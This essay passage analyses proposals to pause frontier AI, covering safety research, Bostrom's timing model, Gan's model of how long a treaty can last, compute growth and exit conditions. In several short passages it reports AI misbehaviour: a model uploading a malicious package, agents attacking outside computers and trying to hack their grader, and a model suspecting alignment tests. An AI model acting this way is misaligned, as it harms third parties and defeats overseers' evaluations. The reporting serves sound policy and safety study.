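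Amodei dismisses the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of the time were barely capable of deceiving, cheating or hacking, which left researchers little to study. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

Researchers would still have plenty to investigate. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software. Amodei acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models, as Olson (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*. Scher and colleagues write that developers still cannot reliably stop models from lying to users, exploiting loopholes in their tasks or giving answers they were trained to refuse. They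 consider these problems much easier than controlling a superintelligence.

Much of this work also takes little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). So 10^22 FLOP is enough to train an existing model with 100 billion weights on about 17 billion more tokens, and the draft would let anyone do that without approval. Experiments that deliberately train a bad behavior into a model and then try to remove it usually need far less compute.

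For outside safety researchers, access to models is a bigger obstacle than compute. They can study the internals of models that companies have released for download, but not those of the strongest models, whose weights companies keep private. A pause meant to help safety research would have to require companies to let outsiders study the internals of those models too.

A pause would also free up people for safety work. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. Engineers who build models can evidently be useful on safety, though a few months is too short to tell how useful.

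The claim that a pause would stall safety research therefore looks weak for a pause of a year or two, but more plausible for one of ten or twenty years. Bostrom expects moderate progress while researchers study earlier systems, because they cannot know which design will eventually matter. Once a system capable of AGI exists, he expects a "safety windfall", with several weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, before the easy discoveries run out.

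Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest problems to appear only in more capable systems. They conclude that people should not build those systems yet, because a failure might be impossible to recover from. The dispute is therefore more about whether anyone could safely study a more dangerous model than about whether existing models will eventually stop being a good guide. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident is a bad sign, because the agents attacked outside computers and also tried to hack the system that was grading them.

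Amodei's September plan slows development but lets companies keep training more capable models, so people who want a full stop think it falls short. Alex Amadori of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, responded to an essay Amodei published in June. He wrote in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that the world must restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its deployment.

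Amodei's own forecasts imply that the slowdown would need to be quite severe. In September he worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm as badly behaved as the one in the incident could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. If that counts as a critical level of capability, progress would have to slow to between a half and a fifth of its previous speed to gain the extra year or two he hopes for. A 14-day wait before using each new model would slow progress far less than that.

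### When safety research makes AI more capable

Many safety methods are dual-use, meaning they can also make a model more capable. The best-known example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI do what people want, and it turned language models into products. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary GPT-3 model with more than a hundred times as many weights.

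Interpretability, the study of how a model's inner workings produce its answers, can also help developers make models more capable. An engineer who can find the part of a model that makes it deceive people may also be able to find the part that makes it bad at mathematics. Evaluations can help developers too. Regulators can use a test of how well a model hacks to decide when to worry, but a developer can also train a model to score higher on it.

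The draft does not list interpretability or evaluation as restricted research, so both could probably continue. New training methods would be harder to study, because any run large enough to need approval could use only techniques on an official list. Someone who invented a way to make models more honest could try it in small experiments but would need permission to use it in a run that large. Officials would have to decide what to do if the method also made models more capable in general.

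A ban on all dual-use work would end much of practical safety research, while a general exemption would let companies relabel their existing work and continue it. The limit on training makes a compromise easier, because a developer who discovers a more efficient method cannot immediately use it on an enormous model. Officials could therefore tolerate small capability gains from research with a clear safety purpose, and keep the details of large gains secret.

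### Who could approve the risky experiments?

For small experiments, a review board is probably enough. Researchers would submit a proposal, and the board would weigh what they might learn from the experiment against the capabilities it might make possible. Biologists accepted a similar system after Asilomar. But the board would need people who understand frontier AI, and most of them have worked for the companies whose proposals they would be judging. It would also struggle to keep up if AI systems proposed thousands of experiments.

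A **shared secure facility** would give outside researchers access to the strongest existing models. It would hold copies on computers cut off from the internet, and researchers would work there under supervision and take out only results that the staff had checked. Companies would object to handing over their most valuable property, and putting every leading model in one building would make it an attractive target for spies. It may be safer for researchers to visit each company's own data centre, provided that the company cannot choose who comes or stop them from publishing findings that embarrass it.

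**Licensed experiments above the limit** are the most permissive option. A licence would let a group train a more capable model to study it, and so gain some of Bostrom's windfall during the pause. But this would create the kind of system the pause was meant to prevent, and give the licence holder knowledge that nobody else had. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations without explaining why an evaluation would need a new model that large.

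A pause could begin without any such licences, because researchers still have much to learn from existing models. Officials could reconsider once researchers had a specific question that they couldn't answer by studying those models. If officials did grant a licence, rival governments should run the experiment together and agree beforehand on what would make them shut it down.

### What would people lose?

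Some of the benefits of AI would continue through a pause. Researchers have used the protein model ESM3 to design a working fluorescent protein very different from any found in nature, and biologists could keep using the model to look for other useful proteins. Many businesses could also benefit from AI they already have but have barely begun to use.

Other benefits need better models. DeepMind's first AlphaFold system predicted the shapes of proteins better than its competitors in 2018, but often not accurately enough to replace laboratory work. Two years later, AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough for many proteins, and using the first version more would not have produced the same results. But AlphaFold 2 was a narrow system that took less than 10^22 FLOP to train, so the draft's compute limit would have allowed it. The main scientific loss from a pause would be general-purpose systems that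 could take over whole research projects, including in fields where nobody has thought of building a narrow tool.

That loss could be very large. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei hopes AI will bring many more cures. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If more capable AI would eventually prevent a quarter of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 15 million more deaths.

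Most of those deaths would come after the pause, since new treatments need years of clinical trials before they reach many patients. The toll would be lower if existing models were already suggesting more promising drugs than clinics could test, because a better model would then only lengthen the queue. Nobody knows how many deaths AI could prevent, but anyone who expects it to transform medicine could reasonably estimate that each year of delay would lead to millions of deaths.

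### Bostrom's case against a long wait

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching gives people more expected years of life as long as

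(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any risk below about 97%.

In practice, people could also wait while researchers made the system safer. Waiting another year is worthwhile in Bostrom's basic model roughly when it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die that year anyway. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

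where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the model recommends launching at once. The table applies it to a few cases, supposing that people could launch superintelligence today.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
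|---|---|---|---|
| By 5% of its level | No wait | No wait | 8.8 years |
| By 20% | No wait | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| By 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| By 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Most of the waits are short. If safety research is fast, it soon completes most of the necessary work, and if it is very slow, waiting may achieve too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the waits, while expecting life after superintelligence to be much better than life now shortens them.

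Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they deploy it widely, because he expects a windfall of safety progress then. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios it is best to reach AGI sooner than we otherwise would, which counts against pausing now. But he does not present the analysis as a policy recommendation, and he thinks the United States and China might sensibly suspend large training runs for a limited time if neither was ahead when dangerous systems were about to arrive.

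The formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, would mean about 200 million deaths annually. The actual figure is 62 million, less than 1% of the world's population, because most people are not old. With the actual rate, the recommended wait rises from about three years to about eight and a half if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year. If the risk starts at 5%, the wait rises from zero to about two years.

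Counting only expected years of life also justifies bargains that almost nobody would accept. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the fraction of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. By the same inequality, killing 97% of humanity for certain would then be worthwhile if the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, since the average across everyone, including those killed, would be 42 years instead of 40.

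The calculation also leaves out future generations. Bostrom did this on purpose and, according to a note on the online version of the paper, may never get round to the analysis that includes them. In an earlier article, Bostrom (2003) argued that if we count everyone who might ever live, lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

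In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that even people alive today care about more than how long and how well they live, since many want their descendants to have a future. He doubts that an average person offered a thousand-year life would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

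A vote might not favour waiting, though. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose if it goes wrong. Many people with cancer would die during a ten-year wait for a safer system that a healthy 30-year-old could expect to survive.

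## How long could a pause hold, and what would end it?

Some of the waits that Bostrom's formula recommends last for years, and rivals might not be able to keep a pause going that long. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan calculates how growing stocks of chips weaken an agreement. In the paper's main example, two countries can sustain voluntary cooperation for just under 19 months.

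### Why the time to respond shrinks

In Gan's example, the follower country is six months behind the leader. This is close to the real gap, since Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months. Suppose the leader halts and the follower only pretends to. The follower progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader. Each month it absorbs a fixed share of the leader's ideas that it still lacks. Because the leader has stopped producing new ideas, fewer are left to learn as the follower gets closer, so catching up takes longer than six months.

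If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed a, the gap in capability is G, and the leader's ideas close a share δ of the remaining gap each month, catching up takes

(1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a) months.

In the full model, research also speeds up over time. The leader's ideas initially supply 81% of the follower's progress, and the follower takes 12 months to catch up. A follower that matched the leader's pace through its own research alone would need only six months.

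These 12 months are the leader's response window, the time it has to find the hidden project and restart its own. The window shrinks as the pause goes on, even though neither country's official models improve. Gan assumes that the total computing power of AI chips doubles every six months, and that research needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. The follower's own research therefore doubles in speed every year. If the follower begins its secret advance a year into the pause, it catches up in 8.6 months, and if it begins after two years, it catches up in 5.7. Inspectors who need ten months to find a hidden project would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

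### What each side will pay to watch the other

Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, but not so burdensome that either country would prefer a race to the pause. In Gan's example, a kept agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before subtracting the burden of monitoring, successful cheating is worth 3.2 to the cheater, and a race is worth 1.0. Cheating that is caught in time leads to a race, so a cheater gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught. A 32% chance of being caught in time is therefore enough to deter cheating.

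If inspectors find hidden projects at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they find one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that to reach 32%, m must be at least

0.383 / w.

With a 12-month window, the required rate is 0.032 per month. After two years of pause, the window is 5.7 months and the required rate has more than doubled, to 0.067. Neither country will pay for a rate above 0.056, because monitoring would then cost it more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating. The required rate reaches this limit in month 18.9, when the window has fallen to 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would rather race than pay for them.

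| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

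Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, which gives both countries more to lose by ending it. Unlike the other figures, the one for cheaper monitoring, month 31.8, marks when the model stops applying, not when cooperation fails. The pause in Gan's model lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheater no longer has time to catch up before the scheduled restart.

Deterring a cheat is also a lower standard than stopping one. With a 32% chance of detection, a government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of getting away with it. Catching nine cheats in ten would take six times as much monitoring by the same formula, which is more than three times what either country would pay for even at the start. A government that feared one successful cheat above all else would therefore refuse this pause from the first day.

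### How much rests on assumptions

None of these dates is a forecast. The follower's lag and its 12-month catch-up time come from judgements in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). Gan assumes the growth of compute, and chooses the cost of monitoring and the values of cooperating, cheating and racing to illustrate the method. That cost covers only money and effort, and leaves out the danger that inspectors will learn how to attack the country they inspect, which is the main obstacle in Coe and Vaynman's theory.

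The result depends heavily on how much a small lead matters. Gan treats the leader as having lost its position once the follower passes the leader's frozen models. But in the same example, a leader that failed to notice the cheating and waited all 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If only being first to build such AI matters, cheating doesn't give the follower a decisive advantage. This also helps explain why the AI Futures Project expects a party that hides 1.5% of its chips to need more than a decade to gain one. Gan's follower does research of its own equivalent to about 1.7% of the leader's compute, but it only has to overtake a leader six months ahead, with the help of the leader's ideas.

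The leader could cheat too, and Gan gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond. If growing compute also shortened this window, and 12 months of full-speed progress were enough to be decisive, cooperation could be sustained only through month 12.4.

A more dangerous race does not always make the pause last longer. In the main example, a race between the two countries carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, but the development scenario behind the model implies 80%. At 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart is not believable until six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Cooperation can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, something other than fear of a restart would have to sustain the pause. If a race carries only a 28% risk, cooperation is worth so little that it fails almost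 immediately.

### Is compute really doubling every six months?

Gan's assumption concerns total capacity, meaning every AI chip installed. Epoch AI also tracks new capacity, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, report that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023.

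Gan's figures should be compared with those for total capacity. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) puts the latest yearly growth in total capacity at 2.6 times, and an older estimate by Epoch AI gives an average of 3.3 times a year since 2022. The last column below is a rough recalculation of Gan's model with the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time.

| Growth of total capacity | Doubling time | Last supportable month |
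|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year (Gan's assumption) | 6 months | 18.9 |
| 3.3 times a year (average since 2022) | 7 months | About 22 |
| 2.6 times a year (latest year) | 8.7 months | About 26 |

Gan's assumption therefore looks too fast for the world as a whole, though it fits some leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. New chips are also better suited to running AI agents, and the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If agents do most of the research during a secret advance, even Gan's assumption may be too slow. But Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it, so growth may slow by itself.

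China's share of the world's chips points to a shorter pause. Since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). China therefore has roughly a seventh of America's compute, far more than the 1.7% that Gan's follower would need for its own research. By Gan's formula, a follower with that share would close a six-month gap in about ten months without any of the leader's ideas, and cooperation could be sustained only until about month 8. If compute doubled every 8.7 months instead of every six, that limit would be about month 15.

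### What a cap on chips would change

The window in Gan's model shrinks because compute keeps growing, so a freeze on new chips would stop it from shrinking. By the same rough calculation, if both countries added no chips from the first day, Gan's follower would need about 15 months to catch up, no matter when it began to cheat. If the freeze took a year to arrange, the follower would need about ten months. Both are longer than the 6.9 months that cooperation requires. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a looser limit, a cap on chip production that allows modest growth.

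Better algorithms could undo some of this. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* studied the advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume, more hopefully, that spending on compute drives algorithmic progress. In their illustration, slower growth in OpenAI's compute delays the arrival of AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. But their model rules out AI that improves itself through software alone, the case in which a chip cap would help least.

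Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, about three times as long as Gan's example allows. Cooperation would have to be supportable until about month 53, because a cheater that began in the last seven months would run out of time. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, compute could then double no faster than about every 19 months, which is less than half the present speed.

Plan A's limit on economic growth would also slow the growth of compute, because countries would enforce the limit by capping compute and trading compute permits, as Rodriguez and Cox explain on the Effective Altruism Forum. If compute doubled once a year, cooperation could be sustained until about month 35. If monitoring also cost half as much, cooperation could last until about month 69, which is long enough. Plan A's open research and audited data centres might well make monitoring that cheap. However, Plan A's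 pause begins with AI at the level of top human experts, where Gan's model of development ends, so these figures are only a rough guide.

### Would progress jump at the restart?

Many opponents of a pause argue that AI might improve much faster after the pause ended than it would have without one. Chips and ideas would accumulate while nobody could use them for frontier training, and developers could then use them all at once. People call this accumulated potential an overhang.

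Gan's model shows how large the effect of the chips could be. In the model, without a pause, the leader needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The table applies the model's formula for progress to pauses that begin at the first milestone.

| Length of pause | Time to the second milestone after restart, if compute doubles every 6 months | If compute doubles every 8.7 months |
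|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 months |
| 1 year | 11 months | 13 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 5.6 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 2.3 months |

Better algorithms would make the jump larger. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, developers could get nine times as much from every chip after a two-year pause.

Supporters of a pause can reply that the second milestone still arrives later in every row if the pause itself is counted, and that safety researchers would have had the extra time. Pausing still lowers the risk of catastrophe in Gan's simulations, which include the faster restart. The simulated risk is 80% if both countries race, but 27% after a one-year mutual pause with safety research, 7% after two years and 2.3% after three. These results assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. If it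 doesn't, the risk after a two-year pause is still 79%.

The simulations also leave out the objection's main point, that rapid jumps in capability are more dangerous than slow ones. In Gan's model, each step up in capability adds a fixed amount of danger, reduced by whatever safety researchers have learned, and taking the step quickly is no worse than taking it slowly. But speed matters if evaluators need two months to examine a model and its successor arrives in one. If the main danger is that people won't have time to react, these figures are too favourable to a long pause.

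A treaty can reduce the overhang by limiting the chips and ideas that accumulate during a pause. If no new chips were added, the restart would take the usual 18 months in Gan's model, however long the pause had lasted. Restrictions on research would also limit new ideas, though less reliably. Even without such rules, companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for frontier training. Gan leaves this out by treating the growth of compute as fixed.

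Another remedy is a gradual restart. Finke suggests raising the limit on training compute in steps, each tied to a condition. If the limit started at 10^24 FLOP and tripled every six months, it would pass 10^26 on the fifth increase, two years after the first. Evaluators would have six months to study each new generation. The steps would have to allow for better algorithms. If algorithms had become nine times as efficient during the pause, the first tripling would let developers train models that would have needed 27 times the old limit when the pause began.

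A gradual restart makes the end of the pause less abrupt, but it also requires the treaty and its inspectors to stay in place for another two years. During that time, any government that wants to race has a reason to leave.

### What earlier treaties say about ending

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) is the most detailed study of how a pause should end. None of the treaties it surveys has criteria for deciding that its purpose has been achieved. They have end dates, exit clauses or both. The START I treaty on nuclear weapons ran for 15 years, and its parties could agree to extend it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date, but either side could leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The United States did so in 2002, saying it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea used a similar clause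 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't accept that it has left.

Finke proposes four criteria for a good exit condition, in order of importance:

1. **Accuracy:** it is met when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to block it.
2. **Sovereignty:** governments keep enough control to be willing to join.
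3. **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether it has been met.
4. **Precedent:** something like it has worked before.

The criteria conflict. A fixed date scores high on verifiability and precedent but low on accuracy, because it isn't tied to safety. A condition based on progress in safety research is the most accurate, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent. Finke also considers waiting for a period without serious AI incidents. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025, about one a day, so the parties would have to decide which ones counted as serious. Anyone who wanted to prolong the pause could also deliberately cause a serious incident.

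Since nobody can yet write a good safety condition, Finke recommends writing it later. The limits would take effect at once and last five years. Meanwhile, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, which must cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI that escapes control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. A government could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to build one.

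This plan lets negotiators sign without settling what counts as safe, but they may never settle it. Extending the pause also requires agreement, so a government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the pause to expire. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the conditions, which would remove that veto but bind the others to rules they had opposed. The pause in Gan's example also lasts much less than five years, unless the agreement slows the growth of chips or makes monitoring much cheaper.

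### Four exits, and how each can fail

| What ends the pause | How it could end too early | How it might never end |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | The date arrives before the safety research is finished | Members extend it every time |
| A safety test | A dangerous model passes | No model can meet the standard |
| Expert consensus | Governments choose experts who want to resume | Some experts always disagree |
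| A vote | One member can block an extension | One member can block a restart |

With a fixed end date, everyone would at least know what they had agreed to. But companies would lobby hard as the date approached, and Finke notes that the limits might also have to cover preparations for the restart, which would make them harder to enforce.

If members vote on whether to continue a pause, the result may depend less on what they want than on what happens if they disagree. Suppose five governments vote independently, and each is 80% likely to favour an extension. If an extension must be unanimous, it passes only 33% of the time. If the pause instead continues until all five agree to lift it, and each is 80% likely to want to lift it, the pause continues 67% of the time. A unanimity rule can therefore end a pause that most members want to keep, or prolong one that most want to end, depending on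 whether they must agree to extend it or to lift it.

**Expert consensus** can take into account evidence that no test captures. One of Scher and colleagues' conditions for ending the halt is a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work. But it is hard to decide how much agreement is enough. In the 2023 survey mentioned earlier, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome. If the pause could end only once nine in ten researchers put the chance lower, that share would have to fall from 38% to 10%. A small panel could decide more easily, but if a nine-member panel split five to four against ending the pause, replacing one person could end it. Finke adds that governments may disagree with the experts about which risks matter or how cautious to be, and may hesitate to let them decide.

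The result of a **safety test** depends on who tries to break the model and for how long, so it is less objective than it looks. Finke describes a defence against misuse that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours. None found a single trick that worked on all ten forbidden requests. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people found one within five days. A pause that ended after the private test would have ended too early. Some researchers instead want a mathematical proof that a system cannot cause certain harms. Many developers consider that impossible for useful AI, so a treaty that required it might make the pause permanent.

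Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it does not prove that the model was hiding anything, or even that the thought changed what it did.

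To see how much weaker, suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model suspects 96% of tests and behaves well in those, but fails the rest. If the model passes one test, the chance that it is dangerous falls only from 20% to about 19.4%. A hundred tests would expose 98% of dangerous models if their failures were random, but they may not be, because a capable model could be most suspicious in the high-stakes scenarios that officials care about most. A harmless model could also fail if it broke a rule only because it thought the situation was staged, and the pause would then continue needlessly.

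Researchers could use the pause to work on this, for instance through interpretability. Finke discusses ending the pause only once people can completely explain a capable model's outputs in terms of concepts they understand. Nobody can do that for a frontier model yet. Even a perfect test would not fully settle the decision to restart, because that decision is about models nobody has built, and officials can test only existing models during a pause. A gradual restart helps, since each increase in the limit produces a slightly stronger model to test before the next increase.

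Gan's figures are a reason to keep each commitment short. A follower that cheated from the first day would need 12 months to catch up, so a one-year pause would end before it could take the lead. A follower that started cheating at month 12 would need 8.6 months, and one that started at month 20 about 6.6, so the parties could renew for eight months and then for six. But a hidden project could continue from one term to the next, so inspectors would have to search thoroughly before each renewal. Companies would also keep their training teams ready in case the next renewal failed, although those teams might do more for safety by working on something else.
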